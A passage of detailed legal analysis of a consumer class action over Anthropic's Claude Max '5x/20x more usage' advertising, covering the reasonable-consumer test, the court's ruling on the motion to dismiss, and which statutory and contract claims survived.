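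Other clauses allow Anthropic to change what it provides. It may alter the content and features of a subscription "from time to time", and it does not guarantee that any particular feature will remain available. In a later section on changes to its services, it writes that it may "increase or decrease capacity limits". That clause plainly covers usage limits, but it concerns changes to them, while the plaintiffs mainly complain about what the multiplier meant on the day they paid.

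Anthropic promised not to change the fee during a subscription period that had already begun, and to give at least 30 days' notice of an increase. The terms contain no such promise about usage limits, so a Max subscriber's allowance could change during a month they had already paid for. The terms also make most payments non-refundable and cap Anthropic's total liability to a subscriber at $100 or the amount paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. For someone who had paid $200 a month for Max 20x throughout, the cap would be $1,200.

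Anthropic warns customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland that a plan may restrict how many requests they can make within a certain time, and refers them to the purchase page for details. This warning appears in their version of the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) but not in the American version.

### What subscribers said they had understood

Kahn's original complaint quotes four public posts by unhappy subscribers, without giving names or dates. One subscriber had moved from Max 5x to Max 20x and expected four times the weekly allowance, because that was "what the plan implies". Another asked why Max 20x added only five to nine weekly hours of Opus 4, and wrote: "At least I'd expect a doubling, since I'm paying twice as much." Five and nine hours are the differences between the two plans' estimates in Anthropic's July 2025 emails, so at least one subscriber had compared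 them.

A third subscriber had used half of the weekly allowance on Max 20x by the third day. The week before, the Max 5x allowance had lasted until Saturday with the same kind of work. "To me this feels like false advertising", the subscriber wrote in a post. Tse quoted other parts of the post as an example of customers' surprise. However, the limits alone do not explain the faster use, and the subscriber may have used up the larger session allowances without noticing.

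The posts show that some customers felt misled, but not how common the misunderstanding was, because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose them and people who understood the limits had little reason to write one. All four compare Max 20x with Max 5x rather than with Pro, so they are better evidence about the 50% saving than about whether Max 5x gave five times as much usage as Pro, which is the question that matters to Smith.

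Engadget found a Reddit comment from someone who had looked at Anthropic's purchase screens and "genuinely thought" they were "getting 20x weekly usage". The commenter learned otherwise only from another Reddit post.

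## Whether a reasonable buyer could be misled

Under California law, Kahn and Smith must eventually show that the multipliers could mislead a significant portion of the people Anthropic wanted to sell Max to. Tse found this plausible, mainly because subscribers pay by the month and may therefore expect five or twenty times more usage over the month. Anthropic had explained that the multipliers apply to each session, but the explanation was too far from the sales pages to end the case.

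### The reasonable consumer test

Judges apply the same test under all three California consumer statutes in the case. The plaintiff must show that the advertising could mislead "a significant portion of the general consuming public or of targeted consumers", assuming those people behave reasonably. Tse took this wording from Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Bodenburg v. Apple Inc* (2025), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

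The law sets no percentage for a significant portion, but it has to be more than a few people who might misunderstand a seller by reading its words unreasonably. The phrase "targeted consumers" allows a court to consider the particular people a seller is addressing, which could help Anthropic. Many Max buyers upgrade from Pro, as Kahn did, and a Pro subscriber who keeps running into the session limit may already think of usage in five-hour stretches. But a newcomer who buys Max on a first visit to claude.com has never hit a session limit. The two sides may well argue over how many buyers of each kind there were.

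California's consumer statutes cover even accurate advertising if it is likely to deceive a reasonable buyer, so Anthropic cannot win just by showing that the multiplier is correct for each session.

### Why judges rarely decide the question early

Judges usually wait to decide whether a reasonable buyer could be misled, because early in a case they may have only the web page and their own reading of it. As lawyers, they are probably looking for a catch. Consumer surveys, testimony and the seller's market research are better evidence of how buyers read the page, but the parties gather that evidence later.

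In Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed early dismissal only if the advertisement itself makes it "impossible for the plaintiff to prove" that it is likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. Tse quoted that standard and added that this "isn't one of those rare cases". The plaintiffs therefore only had to make it plausible that they could later prove that a significant portion of buyers had misread the multipliers.

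Judges sometimes decide the question at the start of a case, though courts have long struggled with when they should, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. In Ebner v. Fresh (2016), a customer bought a tube of lip balm with an accurate net weight on the label, but the dispenser left a quarter of the balm out of reach. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit because nothing else on the packaging could have led her to believe she could reach all of it. In Becerra v. Dr Pepper/Seven Up (2019), the plaintiff argued that the name "Diet Dr Pepper" suggested the drink would help people lose weight. The court did not find it plausible that reasonable people understand "diet" that way.

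Both customers lost because the seller's words gave them no good reason to expect what they did. Anthropic would win for the same reason if its customers came up with the idea of a monthly multiplier entirely on their own.

### The argument for "per month"

The plaintiffs' argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic compares one subscription with another. It tells buyers that Max gives "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", and it sells both plans by the month.
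2. It does not state beside the multiplier what period the comparison covers.
3. Nobody can measure an amount of usage without choosing a period, so the buyer has to assume one.
4. The month is the period in front of the buyer. Anthropic gives its prices per month, and nobody can complete the purchase without agreeing to monthly charges. The buyer therefore expects five or twenty times more usage per month.
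5. Max gives much less than that over a month. A subscriber cannot use more in a month than the weekly limits allow, and the month is equally long on both plans. For people who use their whole allowance, the monthly multiple is therefore the same as the weekly one, which the plaintiffs put at 3.5 or 6.

For the fourth step, Kahn's lawyers argued in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* that people would normally take "usage" to mean the computing resources available "over each subscription period". Tse accepted much the same argument.

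The prices make the fourth step more convincing. Max 5x costs five times as much as Pro, so it would be odd for a buyer to choose it knowing that it provided 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage, since they would be paying more per unit of usage for the larger plan. The "Save 50%" label on Max 20x also supports this step, because Anthropic was comparing two monthly prices, and a buyer would naturally compare those with what each plan provides in a month.

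Courts can consider such clues. In Moore v. Trader Joe's (2021), the Ninth Circuit said the low price of a jar of honey was one of the things a reasonable buyer would use to work out what was in it. The price helped the seller in that case, whereas Anthropic's prices help the plaintiffs.

Someone who reads "20x more usage" without a qualification may assume that it applies over any period, and would then be as wrong about a week as about a month. The argument therefore works even if the buyer was not thinking about months in particular. Kahn's lawyers allowed for this by claiming that a reasonable consumer would expect the multiplier to apply "on a monthly (or at least weekly) basis".

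### Anthropic's argument for "per session"

Nobody disputes that the multiplier is correct for each five-hour session, and Tse said so. Anthropic can also argue that a per-session multiplier was the obvious meaning when it launched Max, before there were weekly limits. On this view, it kept the same promise and later added a second limit.

A product sold by the month can have features that aren't measured by the month. Someone who pays monthly for an internet connection that is "ten times faster" expects more speed at any given moment, not ten times as many films. Similarly, a programmer who keeps having to stop work on Pro after two hours may want exactly what the session multiplier provides. But internet speed is an imperfect comparison, because "faster" describes a rate and "more usage" sounds like an amount. A closer comparison is a phone plan advertised as "ten times more data" that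 gave customers ten times more each afternoon but only three times more each month, and many of those customers would feel misled.

According to Tse, Anthropic next argued that confusion among consumers was unlikely to be widespread or reasonable, since claude.com tells them that Max has both session and weekly limits. This argument addresses both parts of the test, because a few confused people are not a significant portion of buyers, and people who misread the claim because they ignored the available information were not acting reasonably. *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, retells a Reuters report that Anthropic also pointed to its published rules on adjusting the limits.

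The company can reasonably argue that people should take some care over a purchase like this. Max costs $100 or $200 a month, and many of its buyers write software for a living. In Moore, the court expected buyers of a specialty honey to be more careful than everyday grocery shoppers. A Max buyer can find out in a few minutes how the allowance works.

Anthropic also told the court that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360. Neither Pro nor Max came with a guaranteed number of messages, tokens or hours, so a customer could not have bought a set amount of monthly usage.

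A multiple can stay the same while the amounts change, as it did when Anthropic adjusted the limits on Pro and Max by equal percentages in 2026. This point does not address the plaintiffs' main complaint. It works better against a subscriber who complains that the limits changed after the purchase.

In its first motion to dismiss, Anthropic said that anyone who found the advertising deceptive had to make "impermissible leaps", as Mealey's reported. Anthropic probably meant the leaps from "more usage" to "more usage per month", and from a larger session limit to a weekly limit that is larger by the same factor. The first of these is the fourth step of the plaintiffs' argument, and the one Tse had to find plausible for the case to continue.

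### How Tse answered

Tse did not think that the session multiplier settled the matter, because a buyer could plausibly have expected the same multiple per month.

He addressed whether the confusion was widespread by citing subscribers who had complained publicly, and concluded that "at least some consumers are confused". Those subscribers may not represent a significant portion of consumers, but their complaints make it harder for Anthropic to argue that nobody could read the claim this way. The plaintiffs did not need more than that to survive a motion to dismiss.

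The asterisk after "more usage" did not help Anthropic much either. According to Radar Digital, Tse observed that the notice on the sales page mentioned limits but did not tie the multipliers to sessions. The omission matters because a plan with twenty times Pro's monthly usage would also have a limit, so a buyer who expected such a plan could read "Usage limits apply" and still expect it.

The help article is Anthropic's best disclosure, but Constantin quotes Tse's objection that it was two hyperlinks away from the main sales pages. Few people are likely to click through to it unless they already suspect that "20x more usage" needs explaining.

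According to 凤凰网, Tse found the explanation too far from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case at this stage. Anthropic can therefore use the help article again later. The two links would matter much less if Anthropic's records show that most Max buyers opened the article before buying, but the article would help little if hardly any did.

Tse also avoided the argument about fixed usage. He understood Anthropic to be promising a multiple of whatever Pro provides in a month, so he did not have to find that it had promised a particular number of hours or messages.

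### When a qualification can rescue a claim

Sellers often make a short claim in large type and give the details somewhere else. The Ninth Circuit has developed its rules for this mostly in cases about packaged goods, where the claim is on the front of the package and the details are on the back. A court reads an ambiguous front label together with the back, but accurate information on the back does not necessarily make up for a front label that is plainly misleading.

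McGinity v. Procter & Gamble (2023) was about an ambiguous claim. Procter & Gamble sold shampoo and conditioner labeled "Nature Fusion", with a picture of an avocado. Sean McGinity argued that this made the products seem natural, although they contained synthetic ingredients. The court upheld the dismissal of his case because "Nature Fusion" has no obvious meaning and could easily describe a mixture of natural and synthetic ingredients. A shopper who cared about the difference would need to find out more, and could do so by reading the list of ingredients on the back of the bottle.

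The court reached a different result in Whiteside. Kimberly-Clark had printed "plant-based" prominently on the front of its baby wipes and disclosed on the back that they included synthetic ingredients. The court found it plausible that the front would mislead shoppers, and it did not accept that the back label necessarily corrected that impression. Someone who reads "plant-based" may think they know what they are buying and see no reason to turn the pack over.

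The court also explained that a claim is ambiguous if reasonable shoppers would need more information before they could conclude that the seller was promising anything in particular. It is not enough that the words could mean two things.

Some of the packs in Whiteside had an asterisk after "plant-based" that referred to a note, also on the front, stating that the wipes were at least 70% plant-based by weight. The court upheld the dismissal of the claims about those packs. That seems to help Anthropic, which also used an asterisk. But Kimberly-Clark's note directly contradicted the belief that the wipes were entirely plant-based, while Anthropic's note about usage limits did not contradict the belief that Max gives twenty times more usage per month. The words "per five-hour session" would have come closer to doing so, especially if the note had added that the weekly multiple was lower.

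For Max, the rule depends on what a reasonable buyer does after reading "20x more usage than Pro". Anthropic can argue that the claim is ambiguous because it leaves out the period it covers, and that a reasonable buyer would notice and look it up. The plaintiffs can reply that most people would see the multiplier next to a monthly price, assume it applied to the whole month, and pay without noticing that anything was missing. The plaintiffs' account seems more likely, at least for a newcomer who has never used a plan with a session limit.

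Tse appears to have treated the claim as plainly misleading, as far as he could at this stage. He found that the sales pages and billing conveyed the monthly meaning before he considered the disclosures, and he described the advertising itself as "plausibly misleading". His remark about the two hyperlinks makes this less certain, because the distance to a correction should matter little if a claim is plainly misleading. He may have been allowing for the possibility that the claim is ambiguous. Neither Constantin nor Radar Digital reports that he chose between the two categories.

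He may not have needed to decide whether the claim is plainly misleading or only ambiguous, because the plaintiffs survive the motion either way. If it is plainly misleading, the help article cannot correct it. If it is ambiguous, the article could clarify the claim only for buyers who could reasonably have been expected to find the article, and it would take evidence to show how many of them would have looked.

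### The iCloud case

Anthropic would most like Tse to have followed Bodenburg v. Apple. That case also involved an online subscription sold in several sizes, a customer who expected more than she received, and the same three consumer statutes. The customer lost before any evidence was heard.

Apple gives everyone who signs up for iCloud, its online storage service, 5 GB of free space, and sells iCloud+ plans with 50 GB, 200 GB or 2 TB. Lisa Bodenburg chose the 200 GB plan at $2.99 a month. She had read Apple's iCloud agreement, which told customers that their accounts came with 5 GB and that they could buy "additional storage". She took this to mean that she would get 200 GB on top of her free 5 GB, for a total of 205 GB. Apple gave her 200 GB in total, and she sued over the missing 5 GB on behalf of a proposed class of iCloud subscribers.

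The trial court dismissed her case without leave to amend, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in July 2025. The appeals court first rejected her claim that Apple had broken the contract. Judge Milan Smith wrote that Apple had promised additional storage, not an additional 200 GB, and that she had received it because she now had 195 GB more than before. Her private understanding did not matter, because courts interpret a contract by its words.

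Her consumer claims failed for a similar reason. Judge Milan Smith accepted that some customers might have made the same assumption. But it came only from a possible ambiguity in the word "additional", and nothing Apple had expressly stated supported it. For her claims to continue, she had to show that Apple's statements would be "unambiguously deceptive to an ordinary consumer", a standard he took from Whiteside. He held, relying on McGinity, that the plan descriptions removed any ambiguity because they made clear how much storage a customer would have in total.

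Anthropic can draw a fairly close parallel with Bodenburg's case. Bodenburg read "200 GB" into the word "additional", and Kahn and Solomon Smith read "per month" into "more usage". She did get more storage, and they did get more usage. Both companies published a fuller description that would have corrected the mistake. The table shows where the two cases differ, using the plaintiffs' figures for Max.

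| | Bodenburg v. Apple | Kahn v. Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company offered | "Additional storage", in a plan with 200 GB | "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" |
| What the buyer expected | 205 GB | 5 or 20 times Pro's usage per month |
| What the buyer received | 200 GB | 3.5 or 6 times Pro's usage per week |
| Shortfall | 2.4% | 30% or 70% |
| Where the company gave the details | In an agreement that the buyer had read | In a help article two links from the sales pages |

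The most important difference is what the number referred to. Apple advertised 200 GB and delivered 200 GB, and Bodenburg could reach 205 only by adding two figures. Anthropic used its number to compare usage on Max directly with usage on Pro. The equivalent of Bodenburg's argument would be that "20x more usage than Pro" means Pro's usage plus another twenty times as much, or twenty-one times in total, which the plaintiffs do not claim.

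Storage also differs from usage because it isn't measured over a period. A customer with 200 GB has that much space at every moment, so Apple had no period to specify. Anthropic didn't specify the period for its usage claim, which supports its argument that the claim was ambiguous. But this also meant that every buyer had to assume some period, and the monthly price right beside the claim could suggest a month.

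Bodenburg had read the agreement containing Apple's descriptions, so the court could hold her to them without asking how many customers would have found them. Kahn, however, could buy Max without opening the help article.

One part of the opinion is still awkward for the plaintiffs, because Judge Milan Smith wanted an express representation by the seller to support the buyer's expectation, and Anthropic never wrote "per month" next to its multipliers. Tse found that support in the monthly payments, which are context for Anthropic's promise, not part of it. The plaintiffs can answer that the multiplier was an express representation and that the billing only shows how a buyer would understand it. Anthropic's lawyers are likely to keep pressing the point, because the plaintiffs can't support the monthly reading if it requires express words.

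When Bodenburg cited Whiteside in her favour, Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit replied in a footnote that its rule about front and back labels was specific to product labelling and had no clear application to her case. Anthropic can make the same argument, since it sells subscriptions on a website. But Smith also reasoned that Apple had made no deceptive statement. He therefore left open the larger question Whiteside raised, whether a company may use accurate statements to correct a deceptive one. If Anthropic's sales pages were misleading, its reliance on the help article raises that question directly.

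## Which legal claims survived and why

Tse found that the multipliers could plausibly mislead a reasonable buyer, but each of the six claims has its own further requirements. Smith's CLRA claim went forward, as did both men's claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. Tse dismissed the rest with leave to amend. Radar Digital reported that the plaintiffs had until 2 December 2026 to file a rewritten complaint, and that if they did not, Anthropic had to respond to the existing one by 16 December.

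All six claims rely on California law, although Kahn lives in Washington. Kahn (2026) justified this in his June *Class Action Complaint* by pointing to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and to its Consumer Terms, in which Anthropic chose California law for disputes with subscribers. Tse ruled on a longer version that replaced the June complaint.

The claims differ in which buyers can use them, what a buyer must show about Anthropic's conduct, and what a court can award.

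| Claim | Open to people who bought Max for work? | What a buyer must show about Anthropic's knowledge or conduct | What a court can award |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLRA | No | Nothing, for a false claim about quantity; intent, for some other practices | Damages, restitution, injunction |
| UCL | Yes | Nothing about knowledge | Restitution, injunction |
| FAL | Yes | It knew, or should have known, that the claim was misleading | Restitution, injunction |
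| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | It had no reasonable grounds for believing the claim | Damages |
| Breach of contract | Yes | Nothing about knowledge | Damages |
| Implied covenant | Yes | It unfairly deprived the buyer of the contract's benefits | Damages |

### Whether Claude Max is a good or a service

To win under the CLRA, a consumer must show that a seller used one of the practices listed in the statute and that the practice harmed them. Kahn accused Anthropic of four. The best fit is claiming that a product has characteristics or quantities it does not have, since "20x more usage" is a statement about quantity. The others are advertising a product without intending to sell it as advertised, advertising it without intending to meet the demand a seller should expect, and telling customers that it was supplied as previously described when it was not. The demand provision seems a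 poor fit because it targets sellers who advertise a bargain and stock too little of it.

Anthropic objected to the CLRA claim by arguing that the advertising would not deceive a reasonable consumer, that a Max subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service", and that Kahn and Smith are not "consumers".

Companies have won cases with the objection about goods and services. The CLRA defines goods as "tangible chattels", meaning movable physical things, and services as work, labour and services for non-business use. In Fairbanks v. Superior Court (2009), the California Supreme Court held that life insurance is neither. An insurer's promise to pay money if someone dies is not a physical object or a piece of work, and the court did not think that agents' help to customers made the policy a service. A federal judge in Northern California extended this reasoning to software in Ferrington v. McAfee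 (2010) and dismissed the CLRA claims of customers who had bought antivirus programs online.

Kahn pleaded mainly that Max is a service, noting that Anthropic repeatedly calls it one in the Consumer Terms. As a fallback, he alleged that Max is a good because it causes physical changes in computer hardware and so has a bodily form. The fallback is strained because almost anything digital changes the state of some hardware, so few products would count as intangible under this theory.

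The argument that Claude Max is a service is much stronger. Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls each time a subscriber sends a request, and it limits how much of this it will do for each plan. The dispute is about how much of that activity a subscriber can ask for. The subscriber gets no copy of the model, whereas someone who downloads an antivirus program gets a copy that runs on their own computer. A court can see that copy as a product that is neither physical nor a service. Anthropic's best reply is that "work" and "labour" suggest people, and that nobody at Anthropic does anything when a subscriber sends a prompt. But the definition also includes "services", and people ordinarily call phone and internet connections services even though machines do nearly all the work.

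Judge Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic's argument against applying the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) to Max subscriptions "fall[s] short". The CLRA can therefore apply to them, at least for the purposes of this case, and the plaintiffs do not need to amend this part of their complaint.

### Why Smith is a "consumer" and Kahn, for now, is not

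The CLRA protects only individuals who buy goods or services for personal, family or household purposes. A freelance programmer who pays for Max to finish jobs for clients cannot bring a CLRA claim, even if the advertisement misled them just as it would a hobbyist.

Tse dismissed Kahn's CLRA claim because Kahn "hasn't offered enough detail" to show that he uses Max for personal rather than commercial purposes. Tse did not find that the use was commercial. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must accept a plaintiff's factual allegations but need not accept a legal conclusion merely copied from a statute, as the US Supreme Court explained in Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009). Kahn's June complaint addressed the matter in one sentence, which repeated the statute's phrase "personal, family or household purposes" without describing what he did with Claude.

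The rest of his story left the question open at best. Kahn wrote that he wanted Claude Code for "computer programming tasks", needed more usage "to manage his projects", and sometimes had to buy extra usage to "complete his work". A consultant or a person building a game on weekends might use all of those phrases. Kahn alleged that programming interested him from the start, but did not say whether anyone ever paid him for it.

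Smith's claim survived the same objection, even though the passage Tse quoted about him also mentions "how he worked". Tse must have found enough elsewhere in Smith's allegations to make personal use plausible. The word "work" therefore does not by itself disqualify a subscriber, which makes sense, because people often use it for anything that takes effort.

Kahn could probably repair his claim by adding a few facts, if they are true. He could say what the projects were, who they were for, and whether he earned money from them or an employer paid for the subscription. He should also describe his plans when he upgraded in January and April 2026. The CLRA defines a consumer by the purpose for which someone "seeks or acquires" a product, so his reason for buying Max matters more than a paid job that came up later. Mixed use would be harder. Someone who mostly uses Claude for an evening hobby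 and occasionally for a client could make a fair case for being a consumer, but someone who mostly uses it for clients would have a weak case.

If Kahn used Max mainly for business, his lawyers cannot fix this claim by redrafting it, because they may not allege facts they know to be false. He would still have his claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, which do not require personal use.

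Kahn's absence from the CLRA claim hurts the plaintiffs. He bought both Max plans, while the order mentions only Max 5x in describing Smith's upgrade. Until Kahn returns to this claim, the only plaintiff with a surviving statutory claim is Smith, whose plan may have come closest to what Anthropic advertised.

The CLRA also requires a consumer to notify the seller in writing and wait 30 days before seeking damages, which gives the seller time to fix the problem. Kahn had not sent this notice when he sued in June, so he asked only for an injunction and legal costs under the CLRA and said he would add damages later. The expanded complaint followed about twelve weeks later, which left enough time for the notice period to run.

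### The UCL and FAL claims

The UCL is the broadest of the three consumer statutes. According to a guide by the law firm Steptoe, it forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" conduct in "virtually any type of business activity". Each of those three words is a separate basis for a claim, and Kahn used all three. He alleged that Anthropic acted unlawfully by violating the CLRA and FAL and breaking its contract, unfairly by harming consumers without a benefit that outweighed the harm, and fraudulently by advertising in a way likely to deceive.

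The FAL is narrower, covering only untrue or misleading statements made to sell something, and only if the seller knew they were misleading or would have known with reasonable care. Kahn alleged three such statements, the two multipliers and the 50% saving. He cited Anthropic's own emails of July 2025 to show that it should have known they were misleading. Knowledge is one of the easier parts of his case to prove, because Anthropic sets the limits and must know how they compare. Under both statutes, a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), a case about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", that someone who paid more because of a misleading claim meets that requirement.

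Tse found the plaintiffs' reading of the advertising plausible, and the same reasonable consumer test applies under all three statutes. He therefore cannot have dismissed the UCL claims for the reason Anthropic gave in its first motion, which, according to Mealey's, was that the plaintiffs' reading relied on "impermissible leaps." The UCL's "unlawful" theory also rests on violations of other laws, so Smith's surviving CLRA claim should have been enough to support it.

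Tse most likely dismissed the UCL and FAL claims under a rule about remedies from Sonner v. Premier Nutrition (2020), a Ninth Circuit decision that companies now routinely cite against such claims in federal court. That would fit the ruling, because Tse dismissed both plaintiffs' claims under these two statutes, the two that never give private plaintiffs damages.

The rule dates from when law and equity had separate courts. Courts of law awarded damages, while courts of equity granted other remedies, such as injunctions and some forms of restitution, but only when damages were inadequate. The same federal judges can now grant both kinds of remedy, but they still apply the principle that a plaintiff with an "adequate remedy at law", usually damages, cannot get an equitable remedy for the same harm.

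Kathleen Sonner sued Premier Nutrition over Joint Juice, a drink it sold as good for the joints. After more than four years, and shortly before trial, she dropped her claim for damages and asked only for $32 million in restitution, so that a judge would decide the case instead of a jury. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not get restitution because she was seeking the same sum for the same past harm and had not shown that damages would be inadequate. California courts do not require this showing under the UCL, but the Ninth Circuit held that federal courts must apply the federal rule even to state-law claims.

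Kahn and Smith are in a similar position because their basic grievance is that they overpaid, and damages or restitution would give them back the same money. In his June complaint, Kahn asserted in half a sentence that he had "no adequate remedy at law", but he also sought damages for the same overpayment. If the court relied on Sonner, each surviving damages claim weakened the case for restitution, because it was another reason to think that damages were adequate.

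An amended complaint would then need to explain what restitution could do that damages could not. The plaintiffs might argue that if a court decides the multiplier meant "per session", the contract claim could fail and leave some misled subscribers with only restitution. Some federal judges let plaintiffs pursue damages and equitable remedies such as restitution as alternatives early in a case, while others dismiss the equitable claims unless the complaint shows why damages would be inadequate. Kahn's trouble with the CLRA would not be enough by itself to show this, since he can still seek damages through his other two surviving claims.

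Sonner concerned restitution for past harm. Many federal trial judges have declined to apply it to requests for injunctions, because repaying people for last year's subscription does not stop them being misled next year. The plaintiffs would still have to show that they face future harm, which buyers who already know about a deception can sometimes do. In Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark (2018), the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman who had bought wipes falsely labelled "flushable" to seek an injunction, because she wanted to buy such wipes again and could not tell whether to trust the label. Smith and Kahn could make the same argument about multipliers they cannot measure before paying.

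Anthropic's pricing page now gives weekly multiples for both plans, so the company can argue that there is no misleading claim left for an injunction to forbid. The plaintiffs can reply that nothing prevents it from going back to the old wording. They could still get an injunction without the UCL and FAL claims, because the CLRA also provides for one and Smith's CLRA claim survives.

The equitable claims could also go to a California state court. In Guzman v. Polaris Industries (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that dismissals on this ground must leave the plaintiff free to refile in state court, as Sonner herself did after losing in federal court. Anthropic's terms allow this because they send disputes to state or federal courts in San Francisco. But two parallel lawsuits would cost more, and Anthropic could try to move the second one to federal court, where the same problem would come up again.

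### Negligent misrepresentation

A seller can be liable for negligent misrepresentation without having lied. A subscriber has to show five things:

1. Anthropic made a false statement about an existing fact that mattered to buyers.
2. It had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement.
3. It intended buyers to rely on the statement.
4. The subscriber did rely on it, and was justified in doing so.
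5. The subscriber lost something as a result.

Most of these are easy to allege here. Anthropic put the multipliers on the page where people choose a plan, which is good evidence that it wanted them to influence the choice. Kahn alleged that he relied on the multipliers, and argued that his reliance was justified because a subscriber cannot check Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic's main defence is that the multipliers were true for each session. Tse found the monthly reading plausible for the CLRA, so his decision to let this claim continue is not surprising. Anthropic's broader objection, according to Law360, is that the subscribers ignored its actual promises. This objection concerns whether they were justified in relying on their own reading, which is hard to settle without evidence of what buyers saw.

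One rule that could matter later is that negligent misrepresentation in California requires a positive assertion, and leaving something out is usually not enough. The plaintiffs are therefore better off challenging the words "20x more usage" than objecting that Anthropic never published a weekly multiplier.

The other line separates facts from promises. In Tarmann v. State Farm (1991), a California appeals court refused to recognise a claim for a "negligent false promise". An insurer had told a driver it would pay for her car's repairs and then had not paid. The court reasoned that a promise about the future is false only if the person making it does not intend to keep it, which makes the wrong deliberate. Anthropic could say that "20x more usage" is also a promise about the coming month. The plaintiffs should answer that the phrase described how Anthropic had already set up the plans. When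 Kahn bought Max 20x in April 2026, a weekly limit already existed, and the ratio between that limit and Pro's was a fact Anthropic could have looked up.

The date of purchase therefore matters for this claim. When someone bought Max in May 2025, before the weekly limits, the statement may well have been true even on the plaintiffs' reading, and Anthropic adding a limit later would not make it false. Kahn does not have this problem, but part of the proposed class does, because the class period starts on 9 April 2025.

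In June, Kahn listed the advertised 50% saving as a false statement under the FAL and as negligent misrepresentation, but his CLRA and contract claims mentioned only the amount of usage. If the plaintiffs kept that structure in September, the dismissal of the FAL claim leaves negligent misrepresentation as their main way to recover for the "Save 50%" label. An amended complaint could change this, since the CLRA also prohibits misleading statements about price reductions, a provision Kahn did not cite in June.

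### How a multiplier can become a contract term

For breach of contract, a subscriber must show that a contract existed, that the subscriber kept to it, that Anthropic broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. The subscriber does not have to prove deception, and Anthropic's good intentions would be no defence. Kahn alleged that subscribers met their obligations by paying $100 or $200 a month, and that Anthropic broke the contract by not providing five or twenty times Pro's usage per month or, alternatively, per week.

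An advertisement is usually an invitation to do business and not part of the contract, so a customer will have trouble suing over a promise that appears only in an ad. Kahn and Smith have a stronger position because Anthropic repeated the multiplier on the checkout screen, beside the price and above the "Subscribe" button. That made it part of what buyers accepted when they clicked. Anthropic's Consumer Terms also left the description of each subscription to the order process. Without the order screens, the contract would not specify what Max subscribers get beyond what Pro subscribers get.

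Even if the multiplier is part of the contract, its meaning is still open to dispute. Bodenburg lost her contract claim against Apple because her private understanding did not count, and Anthropic can argue that reading the multiplier as "per month" was likewise only the plaintiffs' private understanding.

When a contract term could reasonably mean more than one thing, California judges look at evidence of what the parties meant, generally after the motion to dismiss stage. If that evidence does not settle the meaning, they interpret the term against the party that wrote it. Anthropic wrote all of this contract and gave subscribers no chance to negotiate. Arguing that the multiplier is ambiguous because no time period is stated therefore helps Anthropic under the consumer statutes but could hurt it on the contract claim.

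Anthropic can argue that it did not break a promise about usage because it reserved the right to change usage. If the multiplier became part of the contract because it appeared on the order screens, so did the footnote that lets Anthropic change its plans. The Consumer Terms also let it change capacity limits.

This argument mostly doesn't address Kahn's claim. He alleges that the weekly multiple was already too low on the day he paid, and a right to change a plan later doesn't excuse failing to provide it at the start.

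The argument is stronger against people who bought Max before the weekly limits took effect. They may have received the full multiple at first and then lost it through the kind of change Anthropic had reserved the right to make. California courts place some limits on such clauses. In Badie v. Bank of America (1998), the bank relied on its right to change account terms when it added an arbitration requirement through a notice enclosed with customers' monthly bills. The appeals court refused to enforce the requirement, partly because the original agreements did not cover how to resolve disputes, so customers could not have expected such a change. Anthropic's customers had more warning, because its terms specifically mention capacity limits.

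Anthropic's notice also helps its defense against these early buyers' claims. Anthropic announced the weekly limits a month before they began, so nearly every monthly subscriber had a renewal date in between and could have cancelled before paying for a month with the new limits. Someone who renewed after reading the email would have difficulty arguing that the old terms still applied.

### Tightening limits during a paid month

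Tse rejected the claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. This was very probably the implied covenant claim. The word "unfairly" in Constantin's account could also refer to the UCL's ban on unfair practices, but Tse dismissed the UCL claim too.

The plaintiffs later added an implied covenant claim, which Kahn had not brought in June. It covers a kind of harm that their contract claim does not. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 on the first of the month, and halfway through the month Anthropic halves the weekly limits on every plan. The subscriber gets three-quarters of the expected usage, a loss of $50 at the price paid. But Max still provides the same multiple of Pro, so Anthropic has not broken any promise about multiples, and any claim the subscriber has would need another basis, such as the implied covenant.

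Some of Anthropic's changes to the limits could have affected people in the middle of a paid month. Kahn subscribed to Max for part of the time when Anthropic lowered session limits at peak hours. The September 2026 cut in weekly limits came with only about two weeks' notice, so roughly half of monthly subscribers would have had no renewal date between the notice and the cut. But the plaintiffs filed their expanded complaint six days before that cut took effect, going by Engadget's date, and Anthropic had always described the higher limits as temporary.

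To succeed on the implied covenant claim, a subscriber has to show that Anthropic unfairly interfered with the benefits of the contract. The main obstacle is that the covenant fills gaps in an agreement and cannot override its terms. In the leading California case, Carma Developers v. Marathon Development (1992), a commercial lease allowed the landlord to end the lease if the tenant asked to sublet. The tenant found someone willing to pay a higher rent, and the landlord ended the lease to take the profit for itself. The California Supreme Court held that this did not breach the covenant because the lease expressly permitted it.

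Anthropic's position is similar because its terms protect the fee during a paid month but not the amount of usage. The most likely reason the claim failed is that a judge could easily conclude Anthropic had only done what subscribers agreed it could do.

The plaintiffs' best counterargument is that good faith matters most when one party can change something at its discretion, as the same court said in Carma. If Anthropic could cut usage to almost nothing the day after taking $200, its promise would be close to worthless, and courts try to avoid reading contracts that way. But the exception is narrow. In Third Story Music v. Waits (1995), a record company with the right to license Tom Waits's early songs turned down a deal because Waits objected, which cost a production company its share of the income. The contract allowed the record company to refrain from licensing, and a California appeals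 court upheld its decision because the production company had received guaranteed payments, so the agreement was not worthless without a duty to license. Similarly, a Max subscriber whose limits shrink still has access to Claude, usually with much more usage than a Pro subscriber gets.

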